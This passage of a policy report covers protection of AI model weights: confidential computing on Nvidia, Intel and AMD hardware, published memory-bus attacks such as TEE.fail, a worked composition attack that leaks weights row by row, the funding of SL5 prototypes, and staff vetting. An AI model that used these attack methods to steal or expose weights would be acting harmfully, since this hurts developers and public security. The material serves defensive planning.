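An outbound limit slows a thief who already controls the computers holding the weights. Confidential computing is meant to stop that thief from reading the weights at all. The weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside a protected area of the hardware, which even the machine's operating system and administrators cannot access. RAND's conditions for SL4 include protection against physical attack. In September and October 2025, academic researchers showed that server processors from Intel and AMD do not provide this protection.

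### From an encrypted file to a running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer could run an encrypted model on machines it does not trust. Pattern Labs, a security company, is now called Irregular.

The process depends on a root of trust, usually a secret key that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The key never leaves the chip, and the manufacturer certifies it so that others can later verify that the chip is genuine. The developer has to trust the manufacturer and everyone who handled the chip during production. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip at the factory can install a backdoor that bypasses every later check.

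When the machine starts, secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and blocks anything unsigned. Each program then checks the next one before starting it. The developer still relies on the manufacturer to keep its signing key safe and to write good firmware, because signed firmware can have flaws.

In the next step, attestation, the chip calculates a short digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs a report containing that fingerprint. Anyone with the manufacturer's certificates can then confirm that a genuine chip is running exactly that software. The report does not show whether the software is safe, so the developer needs a list of programs it has reviewed.

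The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary storage until a key manager, the system that guards their decryption key, releases that key in three steps:

1. The program in the protected area creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and includes the public key in its attestation report.
2. The host passes the report to the key manager, which checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved list.
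3. The key manager encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. The host relays this message but cannot read it, because only the protected program has the private key.

The developer must trust whoever runs the key manager or can edit its rules. With Amazon's key service, for example, an attacker who took over the administrator account could add a rule allowing themselves to decrypt the weights. Running the key manager on the developer's own machine closes that route, but the developer's engineers then have to write the code that checks attestation reports, and a mistake in that code could let an impostor through. They also have to remove old programs from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could start a retired version with a known flaw, which would still pass attestation, and break into it after it had received the key.

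Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's conditions for SL4 effectively require the key manager to run inside the protected area, create the key there and never export it. This is awkward to build because some protected areas have no permanent storage. In those, the key manager would have to run without interruption, and a power cut could make the weights unreadable unless a second protected machine also held the key.

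Once the protected program has the key, it decrypts the weights and loads the model. Because the program has full access to the weights, the developer has to trust the people who wrote, reviewed and compiled it. One safeguard is a reproducible build, in which two parties compile the same source code separately and check that they get identical files. The program only loads and runs models, so it can stay the same from one model to the next, which gives reviewers time to examine it closely.

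A large model split across several accelerators also needs encrypted links between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave these links out of their design. The draft SL5 standard requires the accelerators' hardware to encrypt the links, which again means trusting the manufacturer.

### Nvidia's chips and the host they depend on

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that each accelerator has its own burned-in key and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

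To protect the weights, the accelerator needs a host processor with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). Both isolate a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and encrypt its memory so that the rest of the host cannot read it. The weights pass through this confidential virtual machine on their way to the accelerator. In the simpler arrangement, the virtual machine encrypts them again and places them in ordinary memory for the accelerator to read. Newer equipment can use a direct encrypted connection instead, if the processor, the accelerator and any switch between them all support it.

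*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines the system on an H100. The confidential virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the accelerator and can fully configure the accelerator, so anyone who breaks into the virtual machine effectively defeats the accelerator's protection too. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Blackwell still depends on the host's protected area to isolate memory and verify code.

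Gu and colleagues also found the system hard to inspect because most of the relevant firmware is secret. They could not establish which of two small processors inside the chip performs attestation, since an Nvidia talk named one and the company's patents named the other. This secrecy is a serious obstacle for a developer trying to meet RAND's requirement to audit firmware. Their conference slides report that the system secures bulk data moving between host and accelerator, but not always the information around it. Gu and colleagues passed their findings to Nvidia.

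Until recently, the size of the protected group was another limit. In August, Nvidia (2025) published release notes that list support for a single Hopper or Blackwell accelerator, or for eight Hopper accelerators together. The eight-accelerator mode places the accelerators and the four switches that connect them in one confidential virtual machine. Eight H200s have about 1.13 terabytes of memory, but Kimi K3 needs 1.56 terabytes. A developer would have had to split a model of that size between two protected groups and provide its own security for the network between them. The release notes do not list Nvidia's 72-accelerator Blackwell rack, whose host processors come from Nvidia instead of Intel or AMD.

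Nvidia's 2026 generation, Vera Rubin, removes much of this limit. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) describes its 72-accelerator rack as the first to offer confidential computing across the whole system, with encryption on every connection. The rack has about 20 terabytes of accelerator memory, enough for several copies of a two-terabyte model. Nvidia has announced that server makers are producing the racks at scale and shipping them. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing.

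The protection no longer slows chips much, at least by Nvidia's own measurements. Nvidia found minimal slowdown when it ran the open model Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell with the protection switched on. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, it advertises that a full Vera Rubin rack runs at nearly the same speed with encryption as without it.

Other manufacturers' accelerators vary in the protection they offer, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Google announced in November 2025 that its Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models on its own TPU accelerators inside a hardware-protected environment. Google designed the service to protect users' data, but similar technology could protect weights.

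For an accelerator with no such features, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest attaching it to the host's protected area and using hardware rules to block everything else from reaching it. They warn that this is not fully secure, because data travels unencrypted between the host and the accelerator. It would be a poor fit for SL4, since a spy in the building could try to tap that connection.

### Three attacks on the host's memory

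Two research teams published three attacks on confidential computing in the autumn of 2025. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap and, a few weeks later, TEE.fail. All three attacks use a device placed between a server's processor and its memory, so the attacker needs physical access to the server.

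| | Hardware | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to memory that should be protected |
| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Theft of a key used for attestation |
| TEE.fail | Recent Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Theft of attestation and other keys, and misuse of Nvidia's attestation |

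The first two attacks had limited reach. KU Leuven announced that Battering RAM had broken Intel's and AMD's "most advanced security technologies", but the Intel server processors it affected were an older generation. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes an attack on Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs, whereas Nvidia's accelerators rely on technologies that protect whole virtual machines.

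TEE.fail reached those as well. The researchers called the move to DDR5, the newer type of memory, "critical" for this reason, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they took a key from a machine that Intel's checks still rated fully trusted and up to date. The machine's Intel processor uses this key to prove its identity, and with it they could sign false reports for software running without any protection.

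They then presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and ran AI programs, including a language model interface, with no protection. The programs still passed Nvidia's attestation. The team did not have to break into the Nvidia chip, because the checks relied on the host to report which accelerator it was using. On AMD's latest generation of chips, they extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to hide encrypted memory from hostile software.

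Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The drop to under $1,000 matters less for SL4 than for defence against weaker attackers, because an OC4 operation has up to $10 million and could already afford the old price. A criminal group that bribes one technician, or a technician with a grievance and some skill in electronics, can now afford the equipment too.

### How the vendors replied

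Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the method extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. In its reply to the two earlier attacks, Intel (2025) pointed out that it had stated this limit in a 2021 publication, and declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Some newer Intel processors have an optional mode that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

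AMD answered in much the same way, with two bulletins that offer no fix. *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) responds to a report from the Battering RAM researchers, and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) responds to TEE.fail.

Vendors sometimes fix flaws that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers another attack that requires physical access, and AMD released updates against it in December 2025 although it too fell outside the company's promises. That flaw was in code running on AMD's security processor, while the weakness behind TEE.fail is in the circuits that encrypt memory. They encrypt the same data to the same form each time, which reveals patterns. Chuang and colleagues explain that older Intel chips for personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes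 of memory, and that the server chips use weaker encryption in order to protect as much as a terabyte. Intel told them that an update cannot change the encryption circuits in existing processors.

The vendors published their position before the attacks, and it is reasonable for a cloud company with well-guarded buildings. But it is a problem for customers who buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the people in the building.

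### What an SL4 site still has to guard

Confidential computing remains valuable to an SL4 developer because most attackers never get near the server. It can stop a remote hacker who has taken over the host's operating system, or a dishonest administrator who attacks through software. However, Gu and colleagues cite a long series of flaws that researchers have found in TDX and SEV, many of which need prompt firmware updates.

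Data centres still need guards, locked racks and tamper seals even when the chip protects the weights. Technicians who replace failed memory modules have the kind of access these attacks need. KU Leuven names data centre maintenance staff as one possible route and says that the attack leaves no trace. The developer therefore can't rely on its monitoring software to detect the attack, and needs physical evidence that someone has opened a server. It could lock each rack, put a numbered seal on each server's case and have someone outside the repair team check the seals after every visit. If a seal was broken without a work order, staff could shut the server down, inspect it and stop trusting its keys.

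The developer can also make stolen attestation keys less useful. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places, and Intel says owners can use their certificates to show which machines they control. At an SL4 site, the key manager could keep a list of every processor that staff have installed and reject all others. A forged report from a machine elsewhere would then fail. If the key manager had no connection to the outside world, the forger could not send it a request.

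Such a list does not help if a spy has extracted the key of a processor that is on it. The spy could do this before delivery, while the server is in a warehouse or on a lorry, and the developer would then add a compromised machine to its list. Protecting the weights therefore includes sealed shipping and inspection on arrival. Staff also have to take a processor off the list before it leaves the building.

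Accelerators are harder to attack in this way than their hosts because their main memory is inside the same package as the chip, while a host's memory is usually in removable modules. Gu and colleagues note that probing an accelerator's memory would mean opening the package, with a high chance of destroying the chip. However, Nvidia also excludes this kind of attack from its security promises, and a state with a good laboratory and several stolen accelerators could practise on them even if it ruined some. Under the draft SL5 standard, the accelerator's tamper protection might erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion, and the surrounding racks would be shielded.

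Vera Rubin's encrypted connections don't prove that it can resist physical attacks, because the servers that TEE.fail broke into also encrypted their memory traffic. The published attacks were on Intel and AMD processors, so they don't show whether Vera Rubin, which uses Nvidia's own, has the same weakness. A developer would need to know how Nvidia's encryption works, and whether Nvidia promises that it withstands someone with physical access to the board.

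### Leaving the host out

An attack on the host's memory would gain a thief much less if the host never handled unencrypted weights or vouched for the accelerator. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design by Aritra Dhar and colleagues for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, works this way. The weights stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator, which blocks the host from the relevant memory before decrypting anything. It then encrypts the results before restoring the host's access. Dhar and colleagues tested the design with the Llama 2 and Llama 3 language models and reported little loss of speed.

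Running a model takes many small operations, which the host still normally sends to the accelerator in order. Even if the accelerator accepts only signed operations, it can leak data if an attacker chooses the order. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack.

A simplified example shows how it could work. One basic operation multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of weights. If the input is all zeros except for a single one, the result is an exact copy of one row of the table:

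(0, 1, 0) × table of weights = second row of the table

In normal use, the result of the first operation goes to the next stage of the calculation and never leaves the chip. A second operation sends finished answers to the host. Running the model requires both operations, so both have valid signatures. But an attacker who controls the host could run the second straight after the first and receive a row of weights, then repeat this for every other row. A limit on outbound data at the edge of the facility would still slow the theft.

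Thiergart and colleagues see two promising defences. In the first, which Ascend-CC uses, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations arrive in an approved sequence, which requires the manufacturer's cooperation. The second is to merge many small operations into a few larger programs, called fused kernels, and verify that none of them can leak data, alone or in combination. A developer can do this on existing chips, but its engineers have to write and check the kernels.

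Both defences suit a finished service, which repeats the same calculations. They suit research less well, especially interpretability research, where people keep inventing new methods. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether these defences are practical for training, fine-tuning and interpretability.

### Asking for features before the design is fixed

A developer can add guards and seals to a site in months, but only the manufacturer can change the chip. Thiergart and colleagues write that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers must approach manufacturers while they are still planning a chip's architecture. Later, a new security feature may need space on the chip, extra wiring and firmware changes that conflict with a design engineers are already testing.

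Nvidia's record gives a rough idea of the time involved. According to Gu and colleagues, the company filed patents on confidential computing for its accelerators in 2021 and 2023. Nertney and Mandakolathur date the early-access version of their guide to July 2023 and the general release to February 2024. Protection for a whole rack came with Vera Rubin in 2026. General release for a single accelerator therefore came about three years after the first patent filing, and protection for a full rack about five years after it. Development must have begun before that filing, so the real times were longer.

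Intel had publicly described the limits of its host processors' memory encryption by 2021, and the processors that TEE.fail affected in 2025 still had those limits. A developer that wanted stronger encryption in its servers would have had to persuade Intel to add it years before buying them.

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that published the draft standard, wants developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available by then. If a developer requested a new feature in 2026, and it took as long as Nvidia's did to go from patent to full rack, it would arrive around 2031.

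## Why prototypes are funded before anyone must use them, 2025

A developer that decides it needs SL4 or SL5 can change its approval rules within weeks, but suitable buildings, chips and staff take years. In 2025, when no law or customer required a facility at either level, several researchers and funders concluded that someone should pay for the things that take years before any developer needed them. Philanthropists funded much of the early work, although most of the written proposals sought government funding. The proposals are mostly for SL5, but SL4 depends on many of the same slow-to-develop elements, including audited firmware, special boundary hardware and an experienced security team.

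### Years to build, months to need

Accrediting a SCIF usually takes 12 to 18 months, and a new chip feature can take five years or more. Thiergart and colleagues say a developer must also plan its security organisation years ahead. According to IAPS, building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and some features cannot be added later. Each insecure data centre that opens therefore makes the problem harder to fix. IAPS reports that the US companies behind the building boom raised their spending on physical assets by 40% from 2022 to 2024. It also expects limits on energy and permits to push many new sites outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable.

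The need for protection could arise much faster. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. They note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive has said AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. A developer may also not learn what a model can do until after training it. It would then have model weights that a state badly wants, but no data centre secure enough to protect them.

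The resulting gap is easy to calculate:

time without protection = time to build − warning time

If a secure data centre takes three years to build and the need for it becomes clear only six months ahead, the model's weights will lack proper protection for two and a half years. If the computing needed to match a given model keeps halving every eight months, a rival could by then match this one with about a thirteenth of the computing that went into it, so the new building would open too late to protect much of the model's value. Starting the slow work two years earlier would cut the gap to six months.

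Starting early is worth the money if:

chance of an early need × harm avoided > cost of starting early

Suppose, using invented figures, that a prototype costs $50 million and there is a 10% chance that the need arises before an ordinary schedule would be ready. The prototype is then worthwhile if it would avoid more than $500 million of harm when the need arises. IAPS puts the investment behind a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so preventing one or two thefts might be enough. But the harm avoided is hard to estimate, because a prototype only shortens the wait for a full facility.

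This reasoning doesn't justify buying everything early, since guards and seals take only months.

Nevo calls the goal "optionality". The United States would develop the tools for SL5 and decide later which to use. Nevo argues that having the tools does not in itself slow AI progress. That seems right, although the engineers who develop them could otherwise spend that time fixing today's systems.

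### Switching to SL5 within six months

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit think tank. Thiergart led it with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. It had about 40 members that May, and the institute's *2025 Annual Report* gives a figure of more than 100 participants, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre companies. In the draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, but note that those thanked do not necessarily endorse all of it.

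The group wants frontier developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months, while the institute's profile *Lisa Thiergart* gives one to three. All of these periods start at the decision, after years of preparation, so they are compatible with the informal polls in which respondents expected a move to SL5 to take longer than six months.

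A developer could meet a six-month deadline only if it already had a finished building with power and cooling, accelerators with the right security features, and a core of vetted staff. It could then spend the six months moving the weights in, destroying old copies, getting researchers used to the isolated network and letting testers attack the result.

Keeping such a building idle would be expensive, since accelerators lose value quickly. The developer could use it for ordinary work in the meantime, but the machines would have spent months or years under looser rules. Staff would have to check them for tampering before trusting them with the weights, which would use up some of the six months.

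The institute described the group's plan as bringing the right people together, mapping the threats, finding the gaps between current best practice and SL5, and building prototypes to fill them. It also planned to propose research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. The institute thought that without a special effort, SL5 would probably not exist before AI began to automate AI research.

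### What people learn by building one

RAND's benchmarks and the draft standard list what a secure facility should have, but a developer also needs to know how much the security will slow its researchers. Thiergart warned in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation of many government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Thiergart also said it was an open question whether a developer could run models for users at all under SL5.

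The Task Force plans to measure part of this burden. A 2026 project description, MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, offers places on a research training programme and includes measuring researchers' productivity behind an air gap. An experiment could give the same tasks to two similar groups, one on an ordinary network and one on an isolated network. If the isolated group took 10% longer, a developer working that way would lose about five weeks of progress a year. At 50% longer, it would lose four months. A company might accept the smaller loss but not the larger one, so measuring the slowdown could change its decision.

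A prototype also replaces rough cost estimates with actual costs. At an illustrative $40,000 per accelerator, the 16 that ran Kimi K3 would cost $640,000, and a cluster of 1,000 would cost $40 million. The building, shielding, guards and engineers would cost extra, and their public prices are the least reliable.

Some faults appear only when the parts have to work together. A shielded rack still has to let coolant in, for example, and a two-person rule can leave a broken machine idle all night if the second technician is ill. Staff may also get around a rule that makes their work too difficult. It is better to discover these problems at a small test site than in a building that already holds the company's best model. In its description, MATS invites applicants to visit the Task Force's data centre and physically test its components.

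A red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, can find weaknesses that the designers missed. Nevo proposed quarterly exercises led by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The attackers would use zero-days, physical intrusion, deception and employee logins, and some of their methods would be state techniques that commercial testers cannot reproduce. A prototype suits these tests because the attackers can damage it without interrupting a public service or exposing valuable weights.

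A successful break-in proves that the facility has a weakness, but a failed one proves much less, because few test teams will get as much time as RAND's OC4 attacker, which has 100 people and up to a year. A small site also reveals little about problems of scale. A repair procedure that works well for 16 accelerators might be impractical for 100,000, where faults are far more frequent.

Nevo suggested pilot sites that would run trained models but not carry out pretraining, the long first stage of training. Besides being used to test equipment and train staff, these sites could house models in an emergency if they turned out after training to need strong protection. Even a site with a few servers could run such a model for a limited group of users.

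### Why developers wait

Developers have strong reasons to protect models that cost them so much, but Nevo argued that they would invest less in security than society needs because a company suffers only part of the harm from a breach. For instance, if a foreign state hid a backdoor in an American model for use in a future war, the developer would lose no profit in peacetime. IAPS makes the same argument and includes harm to competitors, who may also lose business to whoever stole the model.

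In the invented example above, the $50 million prototype was worthwhile if it avoided more than $500 million of harm. A company that bore only a tenth of the harm would profit from the prototype only if the total exceeded $5 billion. If the harm fell between those figures, the prototype would benefit society but lose the company money.

Rivals also share the benefits. If one developer persuades a chipmaker to add a security feature, the chipmaker can sell the same chip to everyone. Engineers who learn from a prototype can take their experience to another company.

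The first developer to adopt strict security also bears the delay alone. If strict security delays its work by five weeks a year and its competitors do nothing, it falls five weeks further behind each year. Security teams at AI companies pursue stronger security while trying to avoid slowing development, according to multipliercg. A rule that applied to all US developers would remove the disadvantage relative to other US developers, but not relative to foreign rivals.

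Nevo supported this argument with the companies' published plans. In 2025 Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had made no concrete security commitments for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies may do more than they promise, so these plans are imperfect evidence of what they were spending. Anthropic had already introduced its first limits on outbound data in May 2025.

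### The proposals

Nevo's essay appeared in *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of policy ideas from the Institute for Progress (IFP). The essay proposed a national effort over two to three years, led by the White House's National Security Council and science office. The government would begin with a feasibility study, including a search for existing sites to convert. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would then fund or run the small pilot sites.

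If the pilots succeeded, the government and private companies would build full-scale SL5 facilities together at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and partnerships with companies would run them, much like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo gave no separate cost estimate for the pilots.

The programme's other measures would also take a long time. Government agencies would release some of the anti-tamper technology they have kept to themselves, and DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove that it behaves correctly. The Commerce Department would trace AI hardware from the factory to the data centre. Nevo also suggested changing employment law, if necessary, to allow deeper checks on AI staff, citing the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. Each measure would help on its own, so the government could start before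 approving the whole programme.

The IAPS report, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, proposed smaller first steps. It called for DARPA to create two programme manager posts, one for AI hardware security and one for the physical supply chain. Small-business research grants and prizes could pay for further work. The report also recommended a security standard for AI data centres, which would let companies prove their security to investors, insurers and customers. The standard could eventually create the commercial demand that prototypes now lack.

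RAND argued in 2026 that developers could already use proven technology to build secure data centres for running trained models, and urged them to begin detailed design and prototyping. The proposed sites would have fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommended them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be much less suitable for a research team that changes its code every day.

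### The money

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, supported the Institute for Security and Technology in setting up the SL5 Task Force. Neither the institute's annual report nor Coefficient Giving's 2026 funding update includes the amount. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, the funder listed a grant of $240,597 to the institute, but for work on export controls for AI chips. The institute's other donors in 2025 included Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Meta and Longview Philanthropy. Its donor list gives no amounts and covers all of its work, so these donors may not have paid for any of the SL5 work.

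By 2026 Thiergart was running Security Level 5 as a company-style "AI Security Tech Lab", according to MATS, and its staff were building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

Intelligence Security Laboratories, the group developing secure clusters, is a non-profit in Washington. Its profile on F4 Fund's website describes it as philanthropically funded and compares its engineering approach to that used for aircraft electronics and reactor control. Its founding date and the amount it has raised do not appear to be public.

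More figures are available for the organisations that do the research behind these projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists recommended grants from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, including $1,022,000 for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center and $572,000 for IAPS, of which $300,000 depended on matching donations. Both grants were for general support, and the share that went to data centre security is unknown. The published list covers most of the round's $34.33 million and includes neither the Task Force nor Intelligence Security Laboratories.

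The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* covers tools to secure frontier AI, including automated red-teaming and formal verification, but its third-quarter round will fund only a few exceptional projects. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a broader call for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. One reason it gives for the increase is that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more than the same money in two years. The argument for building prototypes early is similar.

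Even with this growth, philanthropists could not pay for a full-scale facility. The 2026 estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) total roughly $1.8 billion across all the funders it covers, with some double counting. Nevo's full-scale facilities would cost more than ten times as much, even at the low end of "tens of billions". Philanthropists can pay for designs, tests and small clusters, but companies or governments would have to pay for the final buildings.

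### Too late, or soon obsolete

Prototypes started in 2025 may already be too late. RAND estimated in 2024 that the strongest defences might take about five years to put in place, and new chip features could take until 2031. If AI begins to automate AI research in 2027 or 2028, the most valuable models will exist before the facilities meant to hold them are ready.

Thiergart partly agreed, estimating in May 2025 that the effort was about three years late, but argued that developers could still make attacks much more expensive and that most of the benefits of AI lay ahead. Stolen models also become outdated quickly, so a facility finished too late to protect one generation of models can still protect the next. This is a good reason to start with guards, isolated networks and small sites for running models, which are available soonest. It is a weaker reason to develop chip features that may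 arrive only after the dangerous period has begun.

A prototype can also become obsolete before anyone needs it. Nvidia's denser racks changed the power and cooling a data centre needs, and Vera Rubin changed the accelerators' security features. A team that spends two years perfecting a secure room for one generation of hardware may finish just as developers stop buying that hardware. Attackers are also changing as AI models become better at hacking.

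Funders can reduce this risk by keeping prototypes small and testing components separately, as Nevo proposed. Walls, entry procedures, trained staff and knowledge of what went wrong should remain useful for longer than the chips. Measurements of how much an air gap slows research may become outdated sooner. Under the draft standard, AI models could run experiments inside the isolated network. If they take over much of the research, the air gap may slow the work less than it does today, and a developer would need to repeat the measurements.

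### Copying without theft

Distillation and open models raise a more basic doubt about whether secure data centres are worth building. Securing a model's weights doesn't prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on answers sold through a public service. Developers also give capable models away, and according to multipliercg, most of the frontier Chinese models known to outsiders have open weights. If a free model will soon match a secret one, an expensive data centre may protect only a lead of a few months.

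This is a serious objection to spending heavily on models that a company already sells widely. It applies less to a model kept for internal research, because outsiders get no answers to copy. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to earn a growing share of a frontier model's value from automated research inside the company rather than from selling access, and they wrote the draft mainly for that situation. A lead of a few months could also matter a great deal if AI were rapidly improving AI.

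Thiergart's other reply concerned sabotage, which becomes more tempting when rivals are close. Even if China had caught up, other states with strong hackers might still attack. But this supports protecting training and research as well as the weight file. A company that plans to publish its weights needs protection against tampering before the release but has no reason to pay for secrecy afterwards.

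### Secrecy and power

A facility that keeps spies out can also keep out journalists, regulators and independent safety researchers. The draft standard is meant for companies that may use their best models mostly internally, where the public would never see them. A few executives could control an extremely capable system while almost nobody outside knew what it could do or how it had failed. Government ownership, as in Nevo's plan, would move some of that power to the state but would not necessarily make its use more open. *Local Compute*, the Foresight Institute's call for small clusters that ordinary people could own, warns that centralisation has its own risks and argues that the average person should have a say in the future.

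Weak security can concentrate power too. One of multipliercg's fears is that a state could use a stolen model for surveillance and military force to make its rule permanent. Companies with weak security can also be secretive about it. IAPS points out that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. IAPS therefore recommended that companies report incidents and near misses to governments.

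Strong security and outside scrutiny are compatible, at least technically. An independent evaluator could work at a terminal inside the facility, under the same rules as the company's researchers, and take out a written report. But a company can implement every security measure on RAND's lists without giving a regulator or the public any say over how it uses the model. Funders who worry about concentrated power could require a prototype's builders to test access for outside inspectors before anyone copies the design.

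### Who should pay

AI companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres, so a charity that pays for their security research is arguably subsidising some of the world's richest companies. The same money could support safety research that has no commercial sponsor. Coefficient Giving says it will keep rejecting many good proposals, so a grant for a secure cluster probably displaces another grant. Defence against foreign intelligence services is also normally the state's job.

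The best reply is that a charity can pay for a prototype sooner and share the results with every developer. A government programme may wait years for a budget, whereas Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. A company might keep its findings to itself. This argument supports small, public projects and gives charities little reason to pay for a full-scale facility that one company will use.

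Governments could get companies to pay for security without funding it directly. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes faster permits and help with power supplies for AI clusters of at least five gigawatts, in return for commitments to security strong enough to resist a state. Thiergart suggested similar exchanges, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations for companies that reach a certain security level. Faster construction would then help offset the time a company lost to security. But a government can ask only for measures that someone already knows how to build, so it would still need the prototype results before it could write the terms.

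## Vetting and supervising the staff, 2025 to 2026

Even a developer that starts early and has the money for a secure building lacks a government's power to investigate the people who work there. A security clearance is a government's decision that someone may see classified information. RAND explains that in the United States, an applicant needs a federal agency to sponsor them and a job that requires access to such information. Model weights are not classified, so guarding a valuable model does not by itself qualify a developer's staff for clearances.

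Top Secret clearances also take a long time, averaging about eight months at the Defense Department's vetting agency in late 2024. Thiergart said in 2025 that the process was too slow for the AI industry. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months, so a developer that relied on clearances would have to apply for them well before deciding to switch.

### Researchers from abroad

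Clearances are generally open only to US citizens, and many AI researchers come from other countries. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. The estimate includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied overseas, so the share without citizenship must be lower. AI companies do not publish figures for their staff.

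Export law can restrict these employees too. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country (permanent residents are exempt). On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and its own foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A similar order could suddenly bar many of a developer's researchers from its best model, even if the developer had vetted them carefully.

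Companies can apply for licences, but each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until it is approved. Some exceptions let companies share certain technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence. According to Just Security, no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, the largest group of foreign-trained elite researchers.

### The five Sensitivity Levels

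The draft SL5 standard includes a private substitute for clearances, called Sensitivity Levels (SenL). A developer assigns one of five levels to every position, based on the position's access to protected models and critical security systems, and reviews the assignments every year. The US government also grades its national security posts by the damage their holders could do, but its regulations in the eCFR have three levels.

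| Level | Checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Two-person approval for critical operations, notice of travel |
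| SenL-5 | The same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

SenL-1 covers staff with ordinary corporate access, perhaps an accountant or a recruiter. SenL-5 is for custodians, the few people trusted with the weights. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact boundaries between the levels to a separate framework document.

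Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's questionnaire for national security posts, which asks about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and police records. A developer can check the answers only against sources that a private company may lawfully use, which exclude intelligence files. Someone who lied on the private form would usually only lose their job, whereas lying on the government's form is a federal crime.

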